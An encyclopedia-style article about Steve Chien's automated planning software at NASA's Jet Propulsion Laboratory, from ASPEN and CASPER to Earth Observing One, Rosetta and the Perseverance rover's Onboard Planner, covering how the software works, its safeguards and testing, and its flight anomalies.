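# Steve Chien and trusted spacecraft autonomy at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory

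## Chien's career and the planning software ASPEN and CASPER

Steve Chien is a computer scientist at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the research centre in California that Caltech manages for NASA. He works on automated planning software, which works out what a spacecraft should do, and when, to meet the goals of scientists and engineers. Software from his teams ran the Earth Observing One satellite and scheduled science for the European comet orbiter Rosetta. In October 2023, their software took over the daily schedule of the Perseverance rover on Mars, where it has raised science productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). When JPL made Chien a Fellow in 2020, it credited him with helping to take spacecraft planning from "a high-risk technology to an established capability". However, few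 missions yet let such software make decisions in flight.

### Command sequences and their margins

Operators traditionally control a spacecraft with a command sequence, a list of timed instructions that they write and check on Earth and then transmit. They cannot steer it in real time because radio signals take too long to arrive. Perseverance has worked more than 200 million miles from Earth, where a signal takes about 18 minutes to travel one way, and a spacecraft in the outer solar system may not receive a reply for hours.

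The people writing a sequence have to estimate, hours or days ahead, how long each activity will take and how much energy it will use. They estimate high because the next instruction will start at its fixed time whether or not the previous activity has finished. If a drive could take anything from 40 to 60 minutes, they set aside 60, and if it takes only 40, the rover sits idle for 20 minutes, awake and drawing power. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) presents the rover's planner as a remedy for this waste of time and energy. The older argument for automation was cost. *Using Iterative Repair to Improve the Responsiveness of Planning and Scheduling* (Chien, Knight and colleagues, 2000) pointed out that complex missions needed large expert teams working around the clock to write and check sequences, at a time when NASA wanted to fly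 more missions on much smaller budgets.

Onboard autonomy is software on a spacecraft that decides what to do next without waiting for instructions from Earth. Chien has worked most on its planner, or scheduler (his papers use both words), which chooses activities and their times so that the spacecraft meets its goals without exceeding limits on power, time, heat or data. A planner can also run on the ground, where people can review its plan before sending it.

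Before a mission hands decisions to a planner, engineers have to verify that the software meets its specification and validate that it meets its users' needs. A planner can pass verification and still fail validation if the specification omits something the mission needs. Both are harder for a planner than for a command sequence, because engineers can rehearse a sequence line by line before they send it, while a planner on Mars will produce schedules that nobody on Earth has seen. Chien (2026) writes in *Trusted AI on Mars* that such software must achieve the mission's objectives and protect a rover that cost billions of dollars and has no replacement.

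### Career and awards

Chien earned his doctorate in computer science at the University of Illinois and joined JPL in 1990. While he was a graduate student, a lecture by JPL's Richard Doyle on problems in space exploration had caught his interest. His first job at the laboratory was on monitoring systems for life support on the space station, according to JPL's *Computer Scientist Helps Spacecraft to "See"*. He now leads the laboratory's Artificial Intelligence Group with Tiago Vaquero, who works on coordinating teams of robots. JPL lists both as supervisors. Chien's title is Technical Group Supervisor in his official JPL biography and co-head in the programme for the October 2026 astronautical congress, and both titles are current.

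Outside the laboratory, Chien founded a workshop on planning for space that has met every other year since 1997. From 2002 to 2004 he was the first president of the council that runs ICAPS, the main academic conference on automated planning. He has also advised the US government. Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, where he served from 2018 to 2021, and he sits on the Army Science Board.

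Chien's awards reflect the technology's move from the laboratory into flight. In 1995 he received the Lew Allen Award, JPL's highest honour for technical work by people early in their careers. In 1999 Remote Agent, an experiment in which planning software controlled the Deep Space One probe, was a co-winner of NASA's Software of the Year award. Chien was one of its many contributors. ASPEN, whose team he led, received an honourable mention the same year. He also led the team behind Autonomous Sciencecraft, which shared the award in 2005. This software let Earth Observing One analyse its images and replan its observations, and JPL names Daniel Tran, Ben Cichy and Gregg Rabideau alongside him for the work. In 2011 the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics gave Chien its Intelligent Systems Award for putting AI planners on working spacecraft.

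NASA awarded Chien its Outstanding Public Leadership Medal in 2025 for leading the deployment of automated scheduling for mission analysis, for ground operations and on board spacecraft. That year it gave a separate medal to his colleague Daniel Gaines for leading and directly implementing the flight software behind Perseverance's planner. ISPRS (2026), the international society for photogrammetry and remote sensing, singled out Chien's role as architect of Autonomous Sciencecraft when it presented him with the new Li Deren Award.

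### How ASPEN repairs a plan

In the 1990s, Chien's group built a predecessor to ASPEN (the Automated Scheduling and Planning Environment), a scheduler for the Space Shuttle payload DATA-CHASER. Chien and colleagues reported that it cut the effort of commanding the payload by 80% and raised the science return by 40% compared with sequences made by hand. The comparison somewhat favoured the software, because operators had only about six hours to produce a plan and no time to refine it. Most planners of that period were custom-built and took a great deal of work to develop, so JPL built ASPEN from reusable parts. Engineers could then describe a new spacecraft to it instead of writing a new planner. The eventual aim was for scientists to command spacecraft directly.

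*Iterative Repair Planning for Spacecraft Operations Using the ASPEN System*, a 1999 conference paper by Rabideau, Knight and colleagues, explains how such a description works. Its central element is the activity, which is anything that takes up time and affects the spacecraft. An activity can be as broad as a request for a survey or as narrow as a single command, and broad activities break down into narrower ones, sometimes in several alternative ways. Each activity has parameters, such as start time, end time and duration, and rules that connect them, such as the requirement that the end time equal the start time plus the duration. Engineers can also tie one activity to another, for example by requiring an instrument's warm-up to end between one second and five minutes before the instrument is used.

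ASPEN then keeps a timeline for every relevant resource and state. Some resources, such as energy, fuel and memory, remain used up after an activity ends. Power does not, so if an activity draws ten watts, those watts are available again when it stops. State timelines track conditions, such as whether an instrument is off, warming or on. They also define the permitted changes, so that the instrument cannot go from off to on without warming. Activities place reservations on these timelines, and ASPEN adds them up.

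A conflict is any point where the plan violates the model. Rabideau and colleagues distinguish ten kinds. Several are unfinished work, such as a broad activity that still needs breaking down, a parameter with no value, or a required warm-up that is not yet in the plan. In others, activities clash because they use more of a resource than is available, come in the wrong order, or need the instrument on while another activity has it off. This definition is broad enough that one procedure can handle both a bare list of goals, which counts as a plan with many conflicts, and a good plan disrupted by events, which has a few.

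This procedure is called iterative repair. ASPEN picks one conflict and then a method of fixing it, usually moving, adding or deleting an activity. It picks the activity and a new time, makes the change, recalculates the timelines and checks for conflicts again. It repeats these steps until no conflicts remain or the user's time limit runs out.

ASPEN makes its choices using rules of thumb, which engineers can replace. Under the standard rules, it first handles conflicts that call for new activities, then clashes on the timelines. For most conflicts it favors moving an activity over adding one, and it deletes activities only a small share of the time, since deletion may remove something a scientist asked for. When looking for a new time, it first tries slots that would cause no new conflicts, then slots that would cause only a few. Engineers also set how often each rule applies, and where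 no rule applies the choice is random. The rules are deliberately simple, which fits earlier experience with the technique. Zweben, Davis and colleagues (1992), in *Scheduling and Rescheduling with Iterative Repair*, used it to schedule ground work on the Space Shuttle and found that some built-in knowledge greatly sped up the search, but that it was possible to build in too much.

An invented example illustrates the loop. A lander begins the day with 100 watt-hours in its battery, and the charge must never drop below 40. Its plan has three activities: drill a hole from 10:00 to 10:30 (25 watt-hours), photograph the hole from 11:00 to 11:30 (20), and transmit the drilling data to an orbiter from 12:00 to 12:30 (30). The orbiter passes overhead at noon and again at 15:00. Solar panels will add 30 watt-hours between 13:00 and 14:00. The battery falls to 75, then 55, then 25 on the energy timeline,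 so there is a conflict during the transmission. All three activities contribute to it, because the energy an activity uses is not restored when the activity ends.

ASPEN would normally try moving an activity. Moving the drilling to the afternoon would create a new conflict, because the photographs would then come before the hole. Moving either the photographs or the transmission would not create one. Suppose the software moves the photographs to 14:00. The plan is then sound, with the battery falling to 75 and then 45, recovering to 75, and ending the day at 55.

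Iterative repair is not guaranteed to find a plan without conflicts. ASPEN keeps no record of the repairs it has tried, which saves time and memory, but it may repeat an unhelpful change or never reach the combination of changes that would have worked. If it reaches the time limit first, conflicts remain. A plan without conflicts may also be a poor one. In the example, moving the transmission would have been just as valid, and the basic method does not compare the two results. Rabideau and colleagues treated plan quality as a separate problem, which they were still working on. They considered systematic search, which covers every combination, but judged that its guarantees were not worth the extra computing. That choice is easy to accept for a tool on the ground, because a person can reject a poor plan or run the search again.

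### How CASPER keeps a plan current

*Using Iterative Repair to Increase the Responsiveness of Planning and Scheduling*, an earlier version of the 2000 paper by Chien, Knight and colleagues, describes a balance that every autonomous spacecraft has to strike. The spacecraft has to plan ahead, because a string of shortsighted decisions can lead to failure, but it also has to react in time when its surroundings change.

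The first onboard planners were slow to react because they worked in batches. Towards the end of one planning period, the software predicted what state the spacecraft would be in and built the next plan from that prediction. Remote Agent's planner needed about four hours to produce three days of plans, using roughly a quarter of a 25 MHz processor. If something failed in the meantime, the spacecraft had to operate without a valid plan. If an activity finished early, the spare time could pass unused before a new plan was ready.

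CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning) applies ASPEN's repair method continuously. It always keeps a plan and an estimate of the spacecraft's current state. In each cycle it takes in the latest sensor readings and any new goals, works out how they affect the rest of the plan, and repairs any conflicts. Chien and colleagues intended it to update every few tens of seconds. They also had it plan the distant future only in outline, because they thought a detailed plan for next week would probably need redoing.

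A planner that runs while the spacecraft acts could change an activity just as the spacecraft begins it. CASPER avoids this with a commitment window of several seconds. The planner cannot change any activity due to start within the window, and every repair must finish within it. A separate process queues updates and repair requests so that new readings cannot alter the plan during a repair.

Suppose the rock in the invented example is hard and the drill uses 32 watt-hours instead of 25. At 10:30 the battery holds 68 watt-hours, not the expected 75. CASPER calculates that the noon transmission would now leave 38, just under the limit, so it moves the transmission to the 15:00 pass.

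| Battery (watt-hours) at | 10:30 | 11:30 | 12:30 | 14:00 | 14:30 | 15:30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 75 | 55 | **25** | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| After moving the photographs | 75 | 75 | 45 | 75 | 55 | 55 |
| Same plan, hard rock | 68 | 68 | **38** | 68 | 48 | 48 |
| After moving the transmission | 68 | 68 | 68 | 98 | 78 | 48 |

Bold figures are below the limit of 40. Operators writing a fixed sequence would have had to allow for hard rock, so they would have booked the 15:00 pass every time and left the noon pass unused even when the rock was soft.

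Chien and colleagues tested CASPER on a harder version of the same problem, using a simulated comet lander based on the Space Technology 4/Champollion mission concept. The lander had about 80 hours to drill three holes, heat samples in its two ovens and send the results to an orbiter. The simulation randomly varied the drilling time, power draw and transmission rate, and gave each oven a 50% chance of failing. The team compared CASPER with two kinds of batch planning: making one plan and never revising it, and stopping to replan from scratch after each failure. They ran all three with best-guess estimates of time and resources, and again with pessimistic estimates padded by one standard deviation.

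| Average per run (best guess / pessimistic) | Science goals achieved | Invalid commands | Seconds to a corrected plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASPER | 24.7 / 15.4 | 2.9 / 1.8 | 1.0 / 1.3 |
| Replanning from scratch | 16.9 / 10.6 | 22.1 / 13.8 | 17.1 / 23.1 |
| One plan, never revised | 2.7 / 1.7 | 61.3 / 48.2 | does not replan |

The largest gain comes from responding to events at all. A plan that ignores them achieves almost nothing, because the lander keeps putting samples into broken ovens. CASPER also outperforms replanning from scratch, but by less than the paper's summary suggests. Chien and colleagues report an overall average of 6.7 goals for replanning from scratch, yet the two results behind it, 16.9 and 10.6, average 13.7. Every other overall average in the paper agrees with its parts, so the 6.7 looks like a misprint, and CASPER achieves about one and a half times as many goals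 as replanning from scratch, not three times as many. CASPER's best score, 24.7, is also odd because it slightly exceeds the 24 goals that the team submitted at the start.

In the pessimistic runs, padding the estimates by one standard deviation made CASPER lose more than a third of its science goals but prevented about one invalid command per run. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an invalid command can do. In the simulation it might spoil a sample, but operators pad their estimates because it might do worse on a real spacecraft.

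CASPER made its one-second repairs on a workstation with a 359 MHz processor and over a gigabyte of memory, far more than Remote Agent had in flight. Each run included some 18,000 updates, mostly battery readings, but only 86 caused a conflict that needed repair. Chien and colleagues acknowledged that the prototype still had limits. It responded only to problems, so if drilling went faster than expected, it did not use the extra time to add another sample. It could also change the plan only between activities, so if a long activity began to go wrong, the planner had to let it finish unless engineers had split it into shorter ones beforehand.

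## Earth Observing One, Rosetta and later flights

### Remote Agent's two days in control

Remote Agent was the first substantial AI software to fly in space. In May 1999 it controlled NASA's Deep Space One probe for two periods totaling about 48 hours. The software combined a planner, an executive (software that turns a plan into commands and monitors them) and a program that worked out which components had failed and how to recover.

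Chien (2022) recounts in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* that engineers checked the executive before launch with a model checker, a program that searches the possible orders of events for ones that cause errors. The checker found several bugs in how concurrent processes interacted. An anomaly still occurred in flight, and engineers used similar methods on a Java stand-in for the flight code to isolate the fault.

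The Remote Agent experiment proved that a planner and an executive could run a real spacecraft. Two days were too short to show that they could do so reliably for months or save money. Remote Agent also planned in batches and did not analyse science data on board. In *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One*, Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2006) present their own software as an advance on all of these points.

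### From one image to the next on Earth Observing One

The team first built Autonomous Sciencecraft for Techsat-21, an Air Force mission. When that mission's launch became uncertain, they moved the software to Earth Observing One, a NASA satellite launched in November 2000 to test new imaging instruments. They had to write the planner's description of the new spacecraft from scratch, but they reused over 80% of the flight software and began test flights about 18 months after the switch. The satellite had completed its main mission, and Chien and colleagues acknowledge that this let them take more risk than they could have with a newly launched spacecraft.

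In one example, from 7 May 2004, the satellite imaged Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, at 13:40 GMT. By 14:18 the software had copied part of the image from the data recorder into working memory. It then ran a heat detector, which looks for pixels whose infrared signal suggests lava and compares their number with the count from an earlier image. By 14:47 it had found increased activity, so CASPER was given a new goal of imaging Erebus again.

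CASPER took 16 minutes to fit this observation into the plan, and dropped an image of the Italian volcano Stromboli to make room. At 15:58 the satellite passed a ground station and sent down a summary of what it had detected. The executive, a commercial program called Spacecraft Command Language (SCL), expanded the new plan into detailed commands, and the satellite took its second image of Erebus at 20:10, six and a half hours after the first. Under the usual procedure, operators would have needed 7 to 14 days to retrieve and process the first image and another 5 to 12 days to plan the second.

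The software could choose follow-up targets only from those that operators had uploaded in advance, along with the times when the satellite would pass over them. JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* counts the Erebus cycle among the software's validation trials, and its log lists only two candidates for the follow-up image, Erebus and Stromboli. The scientists would have liked to request, for example, an image of an eruption on each of the next five passes. However, the predicted time of a pass two weeks away could be off by a couple of seconds, which matters when an image takes eight seconds.

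The satellite's memory also limited planning. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) calculated that a detailed plan for one week would need about 224 MB, but CASPER had 32 MB. CASPER therefore planned only about six hours ahead in detail and kept the rest of the week in outline.

### Safeguards

Earth Observing One had cost more than $100 million. Before the software flew, specialists in each of the satellite's subsystems studied the commands the software could issue and listed the ways incorrect operation could cause harm. Chien says there were over 80. The team then built in every safeguard it could with reasonable effort, at as many levels as possible. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) gives two examples.

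| Level | Hazard: instrument overheats because it stays on too long | Hazard: instrument faces the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operations procedures | Operators check that an "off" command follows each "on" command in time | Operators check where the satellite points while the covers are open |
| Planner (CASPER) | Schedules "on" and "off" together, within the time limit | Schedules turns only while the covers are closed |
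| Executive (SCL) | Switches the instrument off if it exceeds the limit | Blocks turns while the covers are open |
| Base flight software | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the satellite in a safe state if it points near the Sun with the covers open |

Chien counts the hardware as another layer of protection. Autonomous Sciencecraft ran on the data recorder's processor rather than the satellite's main processor, and operators could cut off all its commands at a single interface.

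The layers were not fully independent. Engineers generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's description of the satellite, which kept the two consistent but could also carry a mistake from one to the other. JPL also reports that readings from the satellite sometimes reached SCL too slowly, so engineers left out several checks on time-critical commands. The base flight software, which predated the experiment, was a more independent barrier. It rejected dangerous commands from both Earth and the autonomy software.

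Cichy and colleagues had little time for testing and concentrated on safety, since they could tolerate a missed image but not a damaged satellite. They wrote a separate safety monitor that did not use the CASPER or SCL models and checked outgoing commands for violations. In the first six months of validation, they simulated more than six years of operations. Each new version of the software then had to run without a detected failure for a simulated year on workstations, a month on single-board computers and a week on replicas of the satellite's computer.

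### From six months to more than twelve years

The team handed over control in stages, and this is why some sources date the software's start to 2003 and others to 2004.

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| March 2003 | Cloud-detection software runs on board |
| July 2003 | The satellite carries out plans that the team generated automatically on the ground |
| October 2003 | CASPER, now on board, commands an instrument calibration |
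| January 2004 | CASPER plans and takes its first science images |
| March 2004 | Onboard analysis leads to a follow-up image for the first time |
| May 2004 | The software completes its 20 validation trials |
| November 2004 | The mission adopts it as its main operations software |
| January 2005 | It begins running around the clock |

A start date of 2003 thus refers to tests of the software's parts, while 2004 refers either to science observations under its control or to when the mission adopted it. NASA had planned a six-month demonstration, but according to Chien, the software remained the satellite's main operations software until the mission ended in 2017.

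The software stayed in use partly because it saved money. JPL gives the mission's annual operating cost as $3.6 million in fiscal year 2005 and $1.6 million in 2006. It attributes about $1 million of the reduction to the software, based on an estimate by the mission manager, Dan Mandl of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The $1.6 million must have been a budget figure, because JPL completed its report in August 2005, before fiscal year 2006 began. In 2006, Chien and colleagues still put the saving at over $1 million a year and said it played a large part in NASA's decision to extend the mission from 2005 to 2007.

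The best-known result is a hundredfold increase in science return, which measures data volume, not the number of discoveries. The satellite recorded 97,350 MB in its observations of volcanoes, ice and floods, 116 times the 837 MB that the software sent to Earth. The software sent, for example, only the hot pixels of a volcano or the outline of a flood. The figure is a fair measure of science return only if scientists had no use for the other 99% of the data. That is a reasonable assumption for a probe at Jupiter with a slow radio link, but less so for an Earth satellite whose customers paid at least $1,000 for an image.

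JPL also put a dollar value on the increase. Eight paid images a day, 25 days a month, bring in $2.4 million a year, so a cautious tenfold increase in science would add $21.6 million. This estimate counts data that the satellite did not need to send as extra images sold. The staff savings and faster responses are better evidence of the software's value.

Automation also made the satellite easier to redirect. When equipment failures took out two ground stations that normally provided over half of its contacts, operators had new schedules within hours. *An Autonomous Earth-Observing Sensorweb* (Chien, Cichy and colleagues, 2005) describes a network in which satellites and ground sensors that detect an event can request a closer look from Earth Observing One. By 2006 the network had produced hundreds of images of volcanoes, floods, ice and snow without human intervention.

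### What went wrong

By July 2005 the mission had recorded about 25 anomalies in 22 months. Many were minor, but four led to lost images. Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005), in *Safe Agents in Space*, report that the most common cause was a mistake in the satellite models that CASPER and SCL used.

In July 2004, for example, the satellite passed a ground station but did not start sending its images. SCL's model required the radio's voltage and current to be at the right level before SCL switched the radio on, but those readings were valid only once the radio was on. The ground test system had no real radio, and its simulator always supplied the "on" readings, so no test had caught the mistake. SCL prevented the images from being erased because the satellite had not yet sent them, and operators retrieved them by hand.

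Operators could also disrupt the plan. In January 2005 they switched the radio on manually for an unscheduled contact. CASPER's model allowed the radio to be switched on only if it was off, so the next planned contact now conflicted with the model. CASPER resolved the conflict by deleting that contact, and by the time the operators switched the radio off, it was too risky to put the contact back. Engineers fixed both problems by removing the relevant constraint from the model, which prevented a repeat but left the software with one fewer check each time.

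The largest loss that JPL describes came in February 2005. While trying to separate two overlapping observations, CASPER put the satellite into an abnormal state that it could not correct. Later observations conflicted with that state, so CASPER kept deleting them, and the mission lost 11 images before operators worked out the cause. In June, another overlap led CASPER to open the instrument covers without scheduling their closure. The executive, SCL, detected the open covers and closed them before turning the satellite back towards Earth. The team had designed this safeguard to protect against sunlight.

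Chien attributes most of the anomalies to systems engineering, meaning how the parts of the mission fitted together, rather than to basic programming errors such as mishandled memory. JPL's detailed accounts of 14 anomalies are more mixed, classifying six as software faults, five as modelling errors and three as operator errors. Two of the software faults involved memory, but one of these still supports Chien's view, because each part had worked as intended until the mission used them together in a new way. A table in the satellite's original software overflowed because its designers had never expected the data recorder's processor to issue so many commands.

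Better test equipment would have caught several of these faults. The ground systems lacked a radio, real instruments and a real data recorder, so engineers used simulators instead, and these were sometimes wrong. The team had also built the software as an experiment, so it had not gone through all the tests that operational software normally receives.

### Rosetta: scheduling on the ground

The European Space Agency's Rosetta mission used JPL's planning software without giving it control of the spacecraft. Rosetta went into orbit around comet 67P/Churyumov–Gerasimenko in August 2014, carrying 11 instruments and the lander Philae. *Activity-based Scheduling of Science Campaigns for the Rosetta Orbiter* (Chien, Rabideau and colleagues, 2015) describes a version of ASPEN that helped the agency's staff decide when the orbiter would make observations.

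People reviewed and approved the schedules before they became commands, so the mission had to trust the scheduler to save work and produce sensible plans, but not to keep the spacecraft safe. Planners could change a poor schedule or run the software again, but nobody could do that for a decision CASPER made between ground contacts.

Scientists grouped their requests into campaigns, or sets of related measurements of the comet's nucleus and the gas and dust around it. The scheduler had to fit these within many limits on the orbiter and its instruments. One of the hardest was onboard data storage, which Rabideau, Nespoli and Chien (2015) discussed in a separate paper. The orbiter could free space only by transmitting data to a ground station, so a schedule had to leave enough room for the observations made between transmissions.

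In July 2013 and again in December, while Rosetta was still in hibernation, the team produced prototype plans for six months of the mission. According to JPL, the mission then used the scheduler in operations from spring 2014 to spring 2015 and delivered about 28 plans, each covering roughly a month. The most complex contained 58 campaigns and 2,014 observations. These skeleton plans gave planners a starting point for more detailed planning. Chien and colleagues point out that automated scheduling was only a small part of the ground system. The number of plans shows that the mission relied on the scheduler for routine work, but it doesn't measure how much science the scheduler added.

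### IPEX and Dynamic Targeting

CASPER also flew on the Intelligent Payload Experiment (IPEX), a CubeSat (a miniature satellite of standard size) that operated for about 14 months from December 2013. IPEX tested ways to process images rapidly on board, for possible use on a larger Earth-observing mission. It was much simpler to run than Earth Observing One because it could not actively control which way it pointed. Its flight computer ran Linux, like the engineers' workstations, so tests on the ground closely matched conditions in flight. This removed much of the mismatch that had let modelling errors through on Earth Observing One.

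Autonomous Sciencecraft took about an hour to analyse an image and respond, according to Tech Briefs. In that time a satellite in low orbit travels more than halfway around the Earth, so the spacecraft could observe an eruption again on a later pass but could not react to something just ahead of it. JPL later developed a scheduling prototype intended to cut the delay to minutes.

Dynamic Targeting, a later project of Chien's group, decides what to photograph before the satellite reaches it. The group first tested it in orbit in July 2025 on CogniSAT-6, a commercial CubeSat that Open Cosmos built and operates, with an AI processor from Ubotica. The satellite tilts forward to photograph the ground ahead, and the software searches the picture for clouds. A planner then selects a clear area, and the satellite tilts back and photographs it while passing overhead. The cycle takes 60 to 90 seconds.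 In this test the software only avoided clouds, so a wrong choice would have done little more than spoil a picture. The group intends to use the same method to find short-lived events such as fires, eruptions and storms.

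## How Perseverance's Onboard Planner works and how the mission came to trust it

Perseverance's planner controls when the rover wakes, sleeps and heats its motors, so a bad decision could drain the battery or damage a mechanism that nobody can repair, whereas a bad decision by the software on CogniSAT-6 would have spoiled a picture. The mission accepted this risk because fixed command sequences had left much of earlier rovers' time and energy unused. On Curiosity, which landed on Mars in 2012, activities used on average 28% less than operators had set aside for them. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) takes this figure from a 2016 study by Gaines and colleagues and attributes the difference to very cautious estimates.

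Heating added to the waste because operators had to guess how cold a motor would be and how long it would take to warm up. Chien notes that they allowed too much time, which left Curiosity idle. Such losses matter more each year on Perseverance because its nuclear generator gradually weakens.

JPL began developing Simple Planner in 2016. Simple Planner is the whole system, including the ground tools and procedures, and the Onboard Planner is the scheduler that runs on the rover. Dan Gaines led the flight software, working with Gregg Rabideau, Eddie Benowitz, Vincent Wong and Amruta Yelamanchili. Chien, Wayne Chi, Jagriti Agrawal and Sarah Bhaskaran did much of the research behind the design. Elyse Moffi was the first leader of Simple Planner as a whole, Bekah Siegfriedt led its deployment, and Nick Waldram leads it now.

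### Activities in order of priority

Operators send the rover a file of activities instead of a command sequence. For each activity, the file gives a priority, the range of times when it may run, the resources it needs and any other activities it depends on. The planner works through the activities from highest priority to lowest, scheduling each for a time that breaks no limit. It does not account for what later activities will need, and it never moves an activity it has already scheduled.

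ASPEN and CASPER, by contrast, start with a flawed plan and repair it. The Onboard Planner's method is faster but can miss a good schedule. Suppose a high-priority drilling could start at 10:00 or 14:00, but a low-priority photograph only at 10:00. If the planner puts the drilling at 10:00, it has to leave out the photograph, although moving the drilling to 14:00 would make room for both. Operators can prevent this by allowing the drilling only in the afternoon. They can also predict the problem, because the scheduling tools on Earth use the same core algorithm as the rover, as *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) explains.

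The method is this simple mainly because of the rover's computer, which runs at 133 MHz and must also run the rest of the flight software. Its clock speed is little more than a third of that of the workstation on which CASPER made its one-second repairs in 2000. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, estimate that a scheduling run takes less than 30 seconds, or at most 60, because the planner never reconsiders its choices. Simplicity also made the software easier to check. Chien says the team estimated how much testing different algorithms would need and considered this when choosing one.

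The planner builds a new schedule when a plan begins, when the rover wakes, and when an activity fails or finishes much earlier or later than expected. It also reschedules about once an hour while the rover is awake. A limit on how often the planner can run leaves enough computing time for other software.

Between these runs, a much lighter process checks every second whether to change a start time. If the rover is idle and the next activity is ready, the process can start it early. If the previous activity is running late, the process can delay the next one. If the delay grows too long, the process rejects the activity and the planner looks for a new time.

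### When an activity ends early

An invented example shows what the rover gains. One morning, it is scheduled to scan a rock from 10:00 to 11:00, take photographs from 11:00 to 11:20, and then sleep until an orbiter passes overhead in the afternoon. The photographs may start at any time after the scan, and the scan ends up taking only 35 minutes.

| Method | Scan | Photographs | Optional film of dust devils | Rover goes to sleep |
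|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed command sequence | 10:00–10:35 | 11:00–11:20 | – | 11:20 |
| Onboard Planner, first release | 10:00–10:35 | 10:35–10:55 | – | 10:55 |
| Onboard Planner, second release | 10:00–10:35 | 10:35–10:55 | 10:55–11:10 | 11:10 |

Under the fixed sequence, the rover waits for 25 minutes with its computer on. With the Onboard Planner, the light process starts the photographs as soon as the scan ends. The early finish also triggers a new schedule, in which the rover goes to sleep 25 minutes sooner. If being awake takes 60 watts more than sleeping, this saves 25 watt-hours. The first release could only keep that energy for later sols, but the second can use some of it the same morning for an activity that scientists marked as optional.

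Perseverance uses more power when awake than its generator supplies, so the planner schedules periods of sleep throughout the sol to let it recharge.

Heating makes the problem harder. Motors and some instruments must be warm before the rover can use them safely, and they take longer to warm up in the morning cold. Activities that use the same hardware can share the heating if they run close together. The planner simplifies the calculation by treating the temperature as constant within each ten-minute interval.

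Suppose the camera in the example needs 15 minutes of heating, scheduled to start at 10:45. When the scan ends at 10:35, the camera is still cold. The planner can start the heater immediately, but the photographs can't begin until 10:50. The rover then goes to sleep at 11:10, which saves ten minutes instead of 25.

### Analysis and tests

Before the team wrote the flight version, Chien's research group studied how long the scheduler could take to run and derived a formula for how the scheduler's computation grows with the number of activities, *n*, and heating periods, *p*. The fastest-growing term simplifies to [8 + 128(1 + *p*)³]*n*³, so doubling the number of activities could multiply the computation by up to eight.

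The group also proved that the scheduler always stops, by showing that each part of it does a limited amount of work for any given input. An early version calculated when to start heating by successive approximation, which was not guaranteed to end, so the team replaced that step with a table lookup, which always takes the same time. The proof does not show that the schedules are good, so engineers still had to test them.

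Some ideas worked but did not justify the testing they required. Bhaskaran, Agrawal and Chien built a model that predicted how long each scheduling run would take. The planner has a commitment window like CASPER's, which it could have shortened whenever the model predicted a quick run. The team decided that the gain did not justify the extra code and checks, so the rover uses a fixed-length window.

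Testing began in October 2021, and engineers did most of the testing for the first release in spring 2022. They could not test every schedule, because each delay, failure or change in temperature on Mars can lead to a different one. For Earth Observing One and IPEX, Chien's teams had mainly tested whole scenarios with many variations. Reich and Chien judged that this would not be enough for a more complex rover in a less predictable environment, so the team focused on testing one capability at a time. Parjan and Gaines count 154 requirements, which engineers checked in 32 groups of tests. Reich and Chien later counted 139 requirements, 35 test groups and 182 test cases.

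One group of tests dealt with activities that depend on each other. In one test, engineers deliberately made an activity fail. The planner correctly dropped a later activity that required the first one to succeed. It kept the next two activities, which required only that the activity before them had either finished or never been scheduled. Operators use this kind of rule to keep activities in order without letting one failure cancel the rest of the sol.

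Another group checked a feature that the team had planned for the second release. Operators can send up to 100 activities at once, and the planner limits computing by considering only some of them in each run. Rehearsals showed that plans for several sols needed more activities than the team had expected, so the team moved the feature forward.

Most tests ran on workstations that simulated the rover at six to eight times real speed. Engineers used the same type of computer as the rover's when timing or heating required it, and a nearly identical rover on Earth for complete rehearsals. They also converted plans that Perseverance had carried out between sols 100 and 600 and ran them with the planner in control. With so much real data, the team dropped a formal campaign of randomized tests.

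The testers had this data only because the planner was late. The mission had aimed to start using the planner within 90 days of the landing in February 2021, but the rover ran on fixed sequences for more than two and a half years. The mission lost savings because of the delay, but the testers got hundreds of real plans and a record of how long activities took and how warm the hardware was. Reich and Chien say the randomized tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing.

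By the end of the campaign for the first release, engineers had found and resolved 57 anomalies. They fixed some in the software and dealt with others by giving operators a new rule. Several of the critical anomalies concerned heating, which can continue while the rover sleeps. The main computer therefore has to hand control of the heaters to another unit and take it back later.

### Three trials on Mars

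Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, describes how the mission gave the planner control in small steps. Between May and July 2023 it ran three trials on Perseverance itself:

- In the first trial, the planner controlled the rover for about 30 minutes. It scheduled dummy activities, which moved no mechanisms, started some of them early or late, and stopped those that ran too long.
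- The second trial added communications, sleep and heating, again with dummy activities.
- In the third trial, the planner ran a full sol of real science and engineering work.

All three succeeded. Their main purpose was to confirm that the planner behaved on the rover as it had in the simulator. They did not test whether staff could use it for daily work, because engineers had prepared the plans well in advance.

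The mission rehearsed with a test rover on Earth from 2 to 14 August 2023, with staff working on days they would normally have had off. They wrote a plan, ran it on the rover, and used the results to plan the next sol. They fully met every objective except heating that continued from one plan into the next, which they met in part.

By then, over 150 staff had attended training, in seven sessions with more than ten hours of material. Scientists had to accept that they would no longer know exactly when an observation would happen, but the team told them they still controlled its content and the range of times when it could run. For about the first six months, a specialist in the planner also joined each planning shift.

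The Onboard Planner took over on 5 October 2023. The first release could change when activities started and how long they took, but not their order. Waldram says operators came to trust the planner once they were used to writing constraints and saw the savings. The restrictions on the planner then became the main obstacle to further gains, and lifting them became the team's top priority. The second release, which Parjan and Gaines expected in spring 2024, could reorder activities within the operators' limits, start drives early and add optional activities.

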